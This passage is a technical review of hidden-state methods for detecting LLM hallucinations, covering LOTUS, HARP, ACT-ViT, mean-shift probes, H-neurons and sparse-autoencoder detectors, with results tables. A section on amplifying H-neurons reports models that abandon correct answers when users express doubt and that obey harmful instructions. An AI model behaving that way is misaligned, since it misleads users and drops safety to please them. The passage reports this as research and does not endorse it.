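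Flat PCA, an alternative to Tucker-2, flattens each summary into one row and applies principal component analysis to it. Each new feature then has a separate weight for every combination of layer and entry, which takes 73,728 × 320 = 23.6 million coefficients for the percentile summary. Tucker-2 needs 9 × 5 + 8,192 × 64, or about 0.5 million, because it requires each weight to be the product of a layer weight and an entry weight. Over all three summaries, Tucker-2 needs 1.31 million coefficients for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 1.15 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while flat PCA needs 52.2 million and 45.6 million.

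A random forest, which averages the verdicts of 200 decision trees, turns the 896 numbers into a score.

### The two rival detectors

Sharma and colleagues compared LOTUS with two other supervised detectors, HARP and ACT-ViT.

*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applies singular value decomposition to the matrix that converts the final hidden state into logits. This finds perpendicular directions in the hidden state and ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. Directions at the bottom of the ranking barely change any logit. HARP keeps the bottom 256, scores each token from these with a small neural network, and uses the highest token score as the score for the whole answer.

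Hu and colleagues call these 256 directions the "reasoning subspace" because they hypothesize that the directions carry intermediate reasoning that never reaches the text. They found that the model's original top token stayed at or near the top of the ranking when the directions were deleted, and that 256 randomly chosen directions detected hallucinations much less well (AUROC of 60% to 76%, against 84% to 89% for the reasoning subspace). Neither result shows that the directions carry reasoning. Only a rescaling step and W follow the last layer, so a component that W filters out there can hardly affect the text. It is more likely a residue of earlier computation that correlates with errors.

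ACT-ViT, from the group behind LOS-Net, treats a language model's hidden states as an image, with layers as the height and tokens as the width (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Token Probes*). It shrinks the image to a fixed size and passes it to a vision transformer. Several language models can share this transformer because each has its own linear adapter. For a model with 50 layers and an answer of 512 tokens, the full set of hidden states takes about 0.2 GB.

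### Results on four datasets

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B. The questions came from TruthfulQA (817 questions), TriviaQA without documents (9,960), NQ-Open (3,610) and the English part of TyDiQA-GP (440), which includes a passage with each question. Each model wrote ten answers per question, and these were labelled automatically with no human check. An answer counted as correct if its average ROUGE-L score against the references was at least 0.7, or if its score on BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity in meaning, exceeded 0.5 for any reference.

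The data were split by question. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over five runs. Sharma and colleagues report the within-question measure for only two of the datasets.

| Model | Dataset | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS | HARP, within | ACT-ViT, within | LOTUS, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | NQ-Open | 67.7 | 79.1 | 79.3 | – | – | – |
| | TruthfulQA | 77.5 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 67.8 | 78.5 | 82.1 |
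| | TriviaQA | 88.8 | 92.8 | 91.7 | – | – | – |
| | TyDiQA-GP | 79.9 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| LLaMA | NQ-Open | 80.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | – | – | – |
| | TruthfulQA | 79.6 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| | TriviaQA | 82.5 | 87.8 | 84.7 | – | – | – |
| | TyDiQA-GP | 75.0 | 79.4 | 82.5 | 75.9 | 80.5 | 81.3 |

LOTUS beat HARP in all eight combinations, by 7.1 points on average. Its advantage over ACT-ViT is less certain. LOTUS scored higher in six combinations, but by less than 0.2 points in two of them, and ACT-ViT won clearly on TriviaQA, by far the largest dataset. Six methods that need no labels reached at most 75.4%.

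ACT-ViT's result on TriviaQA required 106 to 122 GB of stored inputs, compared with 29 to 33 GB for LOTUS. The LOTUS figure covers the three summaries before projection. The final 896 numbers per answer would take less than 0.2 GB, so a user who has already fitted the projection could save much more storage.

The within-question scores are the best evidence that LOTUS can distinguish a good answer from a bad one. On TyDiQA-GP they roughly equal the pooled scores. On TruthfulQA they are about six points lower, so some of the pooled score there comes from recognising risky questions.

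The missing within-question score matters more for NQ-Open. The training data included only questions that the model had answered correctly at least once in ten attempts. The test set contained a quarter of those questions, plus every question the model had never answered correctly. Qwen answered only 360 of the 3,610 questions correctly at least once, so about 98% of the hallucinated answers in its test set came from questions it always got wrong. A detector could do well just by recognising questions beyond the model's knowledge. The test set also had only about 280 correct answers, which explains why the LOTUS score varied by about five points between runs.

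Shuffling all answers together before splitting them inflates LOTUS's scores more than ACT-ViT's. When Sharma and colleagues did this, LOTUS gained 2.4 to 11.9 points across the eight combinations of model and dataset, while ACT-ViT gained 0.8 to 5.3. With Qwen on NQ-Open, LOTUS's score rose from 79.3% to 91.1%. A comparison on shuffled answers would therefore have exaggerated LOTUS's lead.

### Hallucinated answers vary in more directions

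A few dozen directions are enough only if hidden states vary mostly along a few dozen directions. To check this, Sharma and colleagues used effective rank, a measure that Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed for signal processing. It is the exponential of an entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

In the version for LOTUS, pᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies along direction i. If four directions have shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective rank is 1.2. With shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 3.6, and with equal shares it is 4. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank never exceeds the ordinary rank, which counts every direction with any variance.

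The measurement used the maximum summaries of Qwen's answers to TyDiQA-GP, one layer at a time, with equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers. In layers 15 to 23, the effective rank averaged 98 for correct answers and 205 for hallucinated ones, and the ratio was between 2.0 and 2.2 in each layer. The top 64 of the 3,584 directions accounted for about 65% of the variance in correct answers and 54% in hallucinated ones.

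Part of the difference comes from the questions. When Sharma and colleagues took one correct and one hallucinated answer from each question that had both, the ratio fell to between 1.5 and 1.6. The rest may arise because a question usually has more possible wrong answers than right ones. Ten correct answers to a question will mostly name the same person or place, while the wrong ones can name several.

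The token embeddings, the model's input vectors, support this reading. They depend only on which tokens the answer contains, yet they had the highest ratio, at 2.9 with equal numbers and 1.9 with paired answers. More varied wording can therefore make the hidden states more varied.

Effective rank can't be used to choose the layers. A classifier on the embeddings scored 76.5%, while classifiers on layers 15 to 23 averaged 86.8%, even though the ratio of effective ranks between the two groups was smaller in those layers. A large ratio means that one group is more scattered than the other, but the two can still overlap. The chosen window isn't always the best. For LLaMA, layers 3 to 11 scored 2.2 points higher on TruthfulQA, and layers 7 to 15 scored 3.2 points higher on TyDiQA-GP.

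On TruthfulQA, the embeddings alone reached 82.3% with Qwen, about five points below the best layer on the same summary. Word choice apparently provides much of the information useful for detection on that dataset.

### Aligning the features of two models

A classifier trained on Qwen's 896 features will accept LLaMA's, but equal dimensions don't make the numbers comparable. Suppose each answer has only two features, and model B arranges the answers exactly as model A does, but rotated by 90 degrees:

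| Answer | Label | Features in model A | Features in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hallucinated | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| 2 | Hallucinated | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| 3 | Correct | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| 4 | Correct | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

In model A, a positive first feature identifies every hallucination. The same rule in model B flags answers 2 and 4, one hallucinated and one correct, which is no better than guessing. The information is now in the second feature. The rule would get every answer wrong if the rotation were 180 degrees.

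The fix is to use model B's second feature as the first, and the negative of its first feature as the second. This changes answer 1's features from (−1, 2) to (2, 1), as in model A. Finding this map requires both models' features for the same answers, but not labels.

Sharma and colleagues apply this idea to LOTUS. The target is the model whose answers need checking, and the source is the model that supplied the trained detector. They give the target's training answers to the source by teacher forcing, so that each answer has features φₜ from the target and φₛ from the source. They then fit

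φₛ ≈ Wφₜ + b

by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. W and b (a different W from HARP's) have about 0.8 million coefficients between them. At test time only the target has to run. The program maps its features into the source's coordinates and applies the old classifier unchanged.

The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Source → target | Dataset | Trained on target | Transferred with alignment | Transferred without alignment |
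|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → LLaMA | TruthfulQA | 89.2 | 87.4 | 63.7 |
| Qwen → LLaMA | TyDiQA-GP | 82.5 | 77.3 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA → Qwen | TruthfulQA | 87.8 | 82.9 | 58.1 |
| LLaMA → Qwen | TyDiQA-GP | 87.8 | 81.8 | 44.4 |

Alignment brought the transferred detector to within 1.8 to 6.0 points of one trained on the target model's own labels. Among answers to the same question, the loss was 2.1 to 3.9 points, so the map preserves differences between answers as well as between questions. Without alignment, both TyDiQA-GP scores fell below 50%, which can happen when a feature has the opposite sign in the other model.

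A linear map can work only if the two models arrange the answers in similar ways, and these results suggest that Qwen and LLaMA largely do. But the models are similar in size, and the experiment used the same dataset for both. It therefore tested a change of model without a change of task, and a user who changes both should expect a larger loss.

### How much does the compression contribute?

Sharma and colleagues repeated the main experiment with other methods of reducing the same summaries, each followed by a random forest. The table gives AUROC in percent and the number of fitted coefficients for LLaMA.

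| Reduction | Features | Coefficients | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | LLaMA, TruthfulQA | LLaMA, TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker-2 | 896 | 1.31 million | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 82.5 |
| Flat PCA | 896 | 52.2 million | 88.1 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 82.0 |
| PCA on the best single layer | 896 | 6.03 million | 88.1 | 86.5 | 89.1 | 83.1 |
| Random projection | 896 | none | 82.9 | 85.4 | 84.3 | 77.2 |
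| Tucker-2, one set of layer weights | 192 | 1.31 million | 88.0 | 87.4 | 89.1 | 81.3 |
| Tucker-2, eight sets of entry weights | 112 | 0.16 million | 86.1 | 86.3 | 88.1 | 81.1 |

With all the training data, flat PCA came within 0.8 points of Tucker-2 in every comparison and was slightly ahead in one. Tucker-2 saves memory and arithmetic but doesn't extract a better signal. Even random combinations of the summaries, which involve no fitting, lost only 2.4 to 5.2 points.

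The results from the smaller versions of LOTUS raise doubts about its multi-layer design. Using one set of layer weights reduces the window to a single weighted sum of layers, and this lowered the score by at most 1.2 points. One well-chosen layer did about as well. The main benefit of using nine layers may be that nobody has to find the best one. The version with 112 features lost at most 1.7 points, so the task requires far fewer than 896 features.

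Tucker-2 has a clearer advantage when labels are scarce, though flat PCA was ahead by about a point in some cases. For LLaMA on TruthfulQA, Tucker-2 beat flat PCA by 2.7 to 4.0 points when the training set was between 5% and 50% of its full size. With a tenth of the questions, its lead averaged 2.7 points across the four combinations. At the smallest sizes, flat PCA could not always supply 896 features, because it can't produce more features than there are training answers.

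The classifier mattered more than the projection. Replacing the random forest with logistic regression lowered the score by 3.8 to 10.1 points on every dataset except TriviaQA, where it rose by less than one point. With LLaMA, LOTUS then fell slightly behind HARP on NQ-Open and TruthfulQA, so some of its lead over other detectors may come from the random forest. Logistic regression can also overfit 896 features if its penalty is too weak, and on TruthfulQA it did better with any one of the three summaries than with all three together.

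### A single shift between averages

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that most of the complexity in hidden-state detectors is unnecessary. They compute the average hidden state of the hallucinated answers and that of the correct ones, and subtract:

δ = μ(hallucinated) − μ(correct)

The simplest possible score is how far an answer's hidden state lies along δ. This gives one feature per answer.

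The experiments used three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The models processed correct and hallucinated answers from the datasets, and the features came from the last token of the best layer. The figures are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ | 83.4 |
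| Position along δ and four other directions | 89.1 |
| Full hidden state, logistic regression without a penalty | 92.8 |
| Full hidden state, logistic regression with a strong penalty | 95.2 |
| Full hidden state with δ removed | 49.9 |

One number thus gives about three quarters of the best detector's improvement over guessing. For logistic regression, the result in the last row follows almost automatically from the definition. Removing δ makes the two averages equal, and the best weight for every remaining feature is then zero. This would happen with any dataset, so the result doesn't prove that the other directions are useless.

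Those directions can help a great deal. Suppose the first feature is a random disturbance, plus 1 if the answer is hallucinated, and the second feature is the same disturbance alone. The averages for hallucinated and correct answers differ only in the first feature, which the disturbance makes unreliable. The second feature can't distinguish the answers by itself, but subtracting it from the first gives exactly 1 for hallucinated answers and 0 for correct ones. Linear discriminant analysis uses the correlations between features to make this kind of correction. A version designed for noisy estimates of those correlations scored 92.0%, closing 73% of the gap between the single number and the best detector. A neural network on the full state did no better than penalised logistic regression.

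LOTUS's projection keeps the directions with the most variance, and δ accounted for less than 3% of the variance in these tests. A projection chosen without labels could therefore, in principle, discard the most useful direction. On TruthfulQA, five directions chosen for their variance scored 79.5%, compared with 92.6% for five chosen using the labels. However, LOTUS lost little with only eight sets of entry weights, so the high-variance directions seem to hold most of the signal in its data.

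Lee and colleagues also report that the variance is distributed almost identically in correct and hallucinated answers, based on a correlation of at least 0.96 between the 20 largest eigenvalues of the two groups. This finding and the effective ranks that Sharma and colleagues measured can both be true, although they appear to conflict. Any two steeply falling lists of numbers correlate strongly, and effective rank also depends on the hundreds of smaller eigenvalues.

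The bigger obstacle to applying the mean-shift result to LOTUS is that the models did not write the answers. In a small test on TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues took δ from the supplied answers and applied it to 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The AUROC was 47.7%, and the δ from the supplied answers was nearly perpendicular to the δ from the generated ones. A single direction may still work on generated answers if it is fitted to them, but the LOTUS experiments do not include that comparison.

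The direction also changes with the dataset. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Between datasets it averaged 0.12 in absolute value, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different subjects. Lee and colleagues conclude that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. Alternatively, δ may partly reflect the writing style of each dataset's false answers, since both halves of TruthfulQA share a style. For Mistral-7B, a probe moved to another dataset averaged only 70% after adapting to 500 of its examples, compared with 93% for a probe trained on that dataset.

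Still, δ has been tested by intervention, unlike the LOTUS features. Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions fell when Lee and colleagues strengthened δ in the model's hidden states, and rose when they removed it. At least for that model and dataset, δ affects which answer the model selects.

### What a person can read from a Tucker coordinate

Each of the 896 numbers is a sum over layers and entries:

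coordinate = Σ uₗ vₑ xₗₑ

Here xₗₑ is the summary value for layer l and entry e, uₗ is the layer weight, and vₑ is the entry weight. There are at most nine layer weights, so a person can interpret them. If they all have the same sign, the coordinate is a weighted average over the window. If the early ones are positive and the late ones negative, the coordinate measures a contrast between early and late layers. A person can also tell which of the three summaries the coordinate came from.

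The entry weights are hard to interpret because each coordinate has 3,584 to 8,192 of them, and none corresponds to a known concept. Their overall sign is arbitrary, so no one could state in advance what a high value means. The random forest makes interpretation harder because it has no coefficients, and a rise in one feature can raise the score for some answers and lower it for others.

A coordinate also cannot identify the doubtful word, because the maximum is taken separately for each entry and one summary can combine values from many tokens. HARP keeps more information about individual words because it scores every token. In an example from its paper, the word "Shanghai" scores 0.73 in an answer that names it as the capital of the United States, while every token of the correct answer scores below 0.01.

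Some properties of hidden states are easier to explain because they don't depend on the coordinate system. Roy and Vetterli proved that rotating the data leaves its effective rank unchanged. For LOTUS, effective rank describes a whole collection of answers, but *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a single text. It arranges the text's hidden states at one layer as a table and counts the directions nearly as strong as the strongest. A high count should mean that the text conflicts with something the model has learned, because the hidden states then have to represent both.

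The prediction held in all six tests, but the effect was weak. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the count had an AUROC against human labels of 63% to 67% on FAVA-Annotation, a collection of factual errors, and 57% to 62% on summaries from RAGTruth. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layer for each model. Raimondi and colleagues point out that the count can't exceed the number of tokens and that long or varied texts may raise it even when they are accurate.

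## A handful of neurons chosen as features

Each LOTUS coordinate mixes thousands of hidden-state entries. The alternative is to keep only a few of the network's existing units, so that every feature is a specific unit, such as neuron 4146 in layer 16. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, did this with feed-forward neurons and found that fewer than one in a thousand were enough to predict many hallucinations. Later studies disagree about whether neurons chosen in one subject also predict hallucinations in others.

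### Measuring what one neuron contributes

The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum of vectors, one from each neuron. Neuron j has an activation zⱼ, which is a single number, and a fixed output direction wⱼ, which is a column of the layer's second matrix. It adds zⱼwⱼ to the output h. Gao and colleagues compare the length of this contribution with the length of the whole output:

CETT = ‖zⱼwⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

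Suppose one neuron adds (3, 0) to the output and another adds (0, 4). The output is (3, 4), which has length 5, so their CETT values are 0.6 and 0.8. These sum to 1.4, so they are not shares of the output. CETT also ignores direction. If the first neuron added (−3, 0) instead, its value would still be 0.6.

CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) introduced the measure in *ReLU² Wins* to find neurons that a program could skip to save computing time. They applied it to groups of weak neurons. In LLaMA-2-7B, the weakest 70% had a combined CETT of only 0.2, and dropping them lowered performance by about 1%.

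For training data, Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without refusing. After GPT-4o marked the tokens that state the answer, they averaged each neuron's CETT separately over those tokens and over the rest. Only the answer tokens of hallucinated responses are positive examples. The non-answer tokens of both kinds of response are negative examples, which discourages the classifier from choosing neurons that are active throughout.

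### Why most weights become zero

The classifier is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. It minimises

prediction error + λ Σ |θⱼ|

where θⱼ is the weight on neuron j and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To see the effect, take a single weight whose error is (θ − a)²/2, so that its best value without a penalty is a. With the L1 penalty, the best value moves towards zero by λ, and it is exactly zero if a lies between −λ and λ. A squared penalty, λθ²/2, gives a/(1 + λ) instead, which is never exactly zero unless a is. With λ = 0.5:

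| Best value without a penalty | With the L1 penalty | With the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

The L1 penalty rises at the same rate even for very small weights, so a weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the error faster than the penalty rises. The squared penalty barely rises near zero, so even a slightly useful neuron keeps a small weight.

Correlated neurons make L1 selection unstable. Suppose two neurons always have the same value and need a combined weight of 1. The L1 penalty is the same whether one neuron has all the weight or they share it, while the squared penalty is lowest when they share it equally. With L1, small random variations in the data therefore determine which of two near-identical neurons keeps a nonzero weight.

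Gao and colleagues chose λ to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons switched off. They call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. The table gives detection accuracy in percent on balanced sets, where guessing gets 50%. The figures in brackets are for classifiers that use the same number of randomly chosen neurons. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last column uses questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine.

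| Model | H-neurons per million | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 350 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 180 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
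| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, and its classifier uses only about nine of them. Those nine gave 70% accuracy on TriviaQA but did worse than guessing on questions about invented things. In every other test, the H-neurons beat random neurons by 7 to 38 points.

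These tests never compare right and wrong answers to the same question, because the model got each training question either always right or always wrong, and each test question contributed only one answer. A neuron that responds to obscure names could therefore score as well as one that responds to fabrication.

The paper also tests the classifiers, without retraining, on the base versions of the same models, from before instruction tuning. AUROC was above chance for all six models and exceeded 86% on TriviaQA for the two Mistral models. The paper concludes that the neurons arise in pre-training. A base model and its tuned version share a layout and have similar weights, so this test is about the easiest possible case of transfer between models.

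### Turning the neurons up and down

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3 while the model wrote. They then measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed a misleading passage, abandoned a correct answer when the user expressed doubt, or obeyed a harmful instruction. All four rates generally rose with the factor, although there were dips in some models. They conclude that H-neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when this compromises truth or safety.

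The experiment provides less evidence about hallucination itself. None of the four tests counts errors on ordinary factual questions, and one treats following the supplied passage as a fault, although a faithful summary must follow its source. Gao and colleagues also do not describe a comparison with random neurons, so some of the change could come from disturbing the model in general.

### Two tests of transfer

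Two follow-ups, one from April 2026 and one from September, tested whether classifiers built on such neurons work on other datasets. The earlier one, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026), used five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six domains. For each model, it trained a separate L1 classifier on each domain and tested it on all six, which gave 36 scores per model. It counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a wrong verdict on whether code was vulnerable. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the five models.

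| Trained on | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86.1 | 58.2 | 61.7 | 60.4 | 63.4 | 51.0 |
| Law | 52.5 | 79.6 | 55.6 | 69.8 | 55.2 | 51.7 |
| Finance | 52.6 | 59.5 | 81.1 | 56.0 | 60.2 | 49.4 |
| Science | 55.9 | 72.2 | 54.2 | 80.2 | 57.2 | 52.3 |
| Morals | 60.1 | 57.8 | 61.8 | 54.7 | 84.6 | 53.0 |
| Code | 47.0 | 50.7 | 50.8 | 54.2 | 50.8 | 58.5 |

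The average was 78.3% within a domain and 56.3% across domains, and every model lost 16 to 29 points. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons.

The averages are more reliable than the scores for single models, some of which are based on as few as 26 test answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on finance, the paper reports 89.0% in its main results and 66.2% in its robustness check.

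Some transfers scored far below 50%. With Nemotron-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 21.0% on moral judgments, and the authors suggest that neurons which accompany errors in one domain accompany correct answers in the other. A simpler explanation may be that both tasks have only two possible answers. If the model answers "yes" too often in one task and "no" too often in the other, a classifier that has only learned to recognise "yes" will rank correct answers in the second task as more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones.

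In the September study, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and its medical relative MedGemma 4B. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly ten times out of ten or not at all. The L1 classifiers for Gemma used nine neurons on TriviaQA, eight on BioASQ and four on NQ-Open. Gemma's AUROC scores, in percent, were:

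| Trained on | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.1 | 86.8 | 72.1 |
| BioASQ | 62.6 | 96.9 | 64.6 |
| NQ-Open | 68.4 | 80.9 | 70.2 |

All six transfers between datasets beat guessing, averaging 72.6%, compared with 82.7% when the training and test datasets matched. The results depended heavily on the test dataset. BioASQ was so easy that the classifiers trained on the other two datasets scored higher on it than on their own. But the BioASQ classifier transferred poorly. With its original threshold, its balanced accuracy on the other two datasets was 50%, no better than flagging everything.

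The labels may explain part of the high scores on BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues count a refusal as incorrect, so a question that Gemma declines ten times goes into the hallucinated group. A classifier could then score higher by recognising refusals, which Gao and colleagues excluded.

### How many neurons do the sets share?

Cavus and colleagues also compared the sets themselves using the Jaccard index, the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number of distinct neurons across both. For comparisons within Gemma, they used the TriviaQA set from a second run, which selected ten neurons.

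| First set | Second set | Shared neurons | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA (10) | Gemma, BioASQ (8) | 4 | 0.286 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA (10) | Gemma, NQ-Open (4) | 1 | 0.077 |
| Gemma, BioASQ (8) | Gemma, NQ-Open (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA (9) | MedGemma, BioASQ (7) | 3 | 0.231 |

The last row changes both the model and the dataset. The two sets have 9 and 7 neurons and share 3, so the overlap is 3 of 13 distinct neurons, or 0.231. Each model has 348,160 feed-forward neurons, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 0.0002 neurons on average. The probability of sharing three or more by chance is about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

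That rules out pure chance, but chance is a weak alternative explanation. Some neurons vary far more than others, and an L1 classifier may select those whatever it is trained to predict. The comparison is also possible only because the two models are variants of one another, so neuron 4146 in layer 16 is the same unit in both.

Repeating the selection on the same data gives a better baseline. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier on resampled training data from a single dataset, the average Jaccard index was only 0.45 to 0.69. Vaddi and Vaddi got 0.47 by changing the random seed. The overlap of 0.286 between trivia and biomedicine is therefore roughly half the overlap between repeated selections on one dataset.

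### Do the two studies conflict?

Both studies trained classifiers on TriviaQA, so the fairest comparison starts there. Vaddi and Vaddi's TriviaQA-trained classifiers averaged 59% on the other five domains in their study, while Cavus and colleagues' classifier averaged 79% on BioASQ and NQ-Open. However, BioASQ and NQ-Open are much closer to TriviaQA, since all three consist of short factual questions answered in free text. In Vaddi and Vaddi's other five domains, the model chooses from two to five options.

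How well a classifier transfers between domains may depend more on the form of the answer than on the subject. In the six-domain table, transfer is best between law and science. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to shared logical reasoning, but law and science are also the only two domains with ordinary multiple-choice questions. Classifiers did not transfer between morals and code, which share a two-option format, but even a classifier trained on code could hardly detect code errors.

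Medical question sets allow a partial check because they share a subject. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained and tested probes on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions and two sets of questions about research papers. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes averaged 80% AUROC when transferred between sets of the same kind and 63% when transferred between exam and research questions. Across all four models, the averages were 67% and 55%.

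Probes can fail to transfer even between fields of the same reference. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write references to computer science papers and trained hidden-state probes to detect errors in each field, such as author or year. The probes scored 81% to 92% on their own field and 46% to 59% on the others, so a probe for wrong authors was almost useless for detecting wrong years.

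The measured results of the two transfer studies are therefore compatible, though their absolute scores are not quite comparable. Cavus and colleagues dropped borderline questions, which makes detection easier in all their tests. Vaddi and Vaddi also left out the division by ‖h‖ in CETT, so their features depend on the overall size of the activations, which can vary between types of prompt.

The disagreement is about what failed transfer means. Vaddi and Vaddi infer separate groups of neurons but do not measure their overlap. In the September study, the BioASQ and NQ-Open classifiers had no neurons in common, yet each worked to some extent on the other's dataset. Transfer could equally be poor because the same neurons need different weights.

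### Why different neurons can carry the same signal

Suppose thousands of neurons each differ in activation by 0.2 standard deviations between hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers. If the values follow a normal distribution, a single neuron has an AUROC of 55.6%. Averaging 50 such neurons with independent noise increases the difference to 0.2 × √50 = 1.41 standard deviations and the AUROC to 84%. Any 50 of these neurons would give the same result, so two classifiers could perform equally well with no neurons in common. Selection still helps when a classifier can use only a few neurons, since one unusually good neuron with a difference of 1.0 reaches 76% alone.

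Vankadaru and colleagues found that selected neurons beat random ones mainly in sets smaller than about 50, and that the advantage had disappeared by about 300. With 500 random neurons from the best layer, AUROC was between 76% and 86% depending on the model, within 0.7 points of their best probes. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) reports something similar for general questions. It selected neurons on one set of facts, CounterFact, and trained new classifiers with the same neurons on other question-answering datasets. These classifiers performed about as well as probes on the model's internal representations, but larger sets of random neurons were also competitive.

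The medical result probably overstates how widely the hallucination signal is spread, because it pools four datasets with very different error rates. PMC-LLaMA-7B, for example, was wrong on 75% of one set of exam questions and 7% of one set of research questions, so any neuron that distinguishes exams from research papers helps predict errors. The pooled AUROC for this model was 77%, but on the exam sets alone it was about 60%.

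The selections are also unstable because neurons are correlated with each other. In the September study, 19 of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the set. Replacing the L1 penalty with a squared one left at most a quarter of the original neurons at the top of the ranking.

Chen, Quan and colleagues tried to make the selection more stable. They added a small squared penalty to the L1 penalty, which lets correlated neurons enter the model together, and repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data. They kept only neurons with positive weights that appeared in more than 60% of the fits, which left between 30 and 224 per field, out of 1.77 million. This makes the list more repeatable, but an excluded neuron may still carry much the same information as a selected one.

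### Sparse autoencoders and HalluSAE

A single neuron often takes part in many unrelated concepts, which makes even a stable list hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It is a small network that re-expresses a hidden state x as a sum of many possible features, of which only a few are active at a time:

x ≈ Σ sᵢdᵢ

Here sᵢ is the activation of feature i, which is usually zero, and dᵢ is the feature's direction in the hidden state. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

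*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used ready-made autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B. These turn each 3,584-entry hidden state into 131,072 features, of which about 30 are active. The paper's detector has three stages.

The first step is to choose the layers. At each layer, the method measures the squared distance between an answer's features and the average features of factual answers. It selects the layers from where the gap between hallucinated and factual answers starts to grow steadily to where it peaks, which are layers 23 to 35 of 42. Because the gap increases about twentyfold, the paper compares its growth to a phase transition in physics. But squared distances also increase when activations simply get larger with depth, as neuron outputs do in LLaMA, so the rise alone doesn't prove an abrupt change in what the model represents.

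The second stage selects 100 features by how far each one favours the wrong answer over the right one:

Cᵢ = sᵢdᵢ · (u_wrong − u_correct)

The vectors u_wrong and u_correct are the columns of the final matrix that produce the logits of the two answer tokens. If sᵢ is 2, and dᵢ has a dot product of 0.5 with u_wrong and −0.1 with u_correct, then Cᵢ is 2 × (0.5 − (−0.1)) = 1.2. The feature directly raises the wrong token's logit by 1.2 relative to the correct one. This calculation leaves out the 6 to 18 later layers, which can amplify or cancel the effect.

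In the third stage, a logistic regression with an L1 penalty converts the 100 activations into a score. It was trained on HaluEval answers that GPT-4o labelled and human reviewers checked, and tested on 360 others and on 4,000 TriviaQA answers. The table gives AUROC in percent. HaloScope is a detector that uses full hidden states from several layers.

| Detector | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
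| SAPLMA | 79.1 | 64.3 |
| HaloScope | 84.4 | 78.9 |
| HalluSAE | 92.9 | 80.4 |

The lead over HaloScope shrinks from 8.5 points on the familiar dataset to 1.5 on the unfamiliar one. Choosing the right features mattered more than choosing the right layers. A hundred random features from the same layers scored 76% and 68%, while features selected by Cᵢ from all 42 layers scored up to 91% and 79%. The paper's appendix also gives 84.0% for HalluSAE on TriviaQA, so its figures are not entirely consistent.

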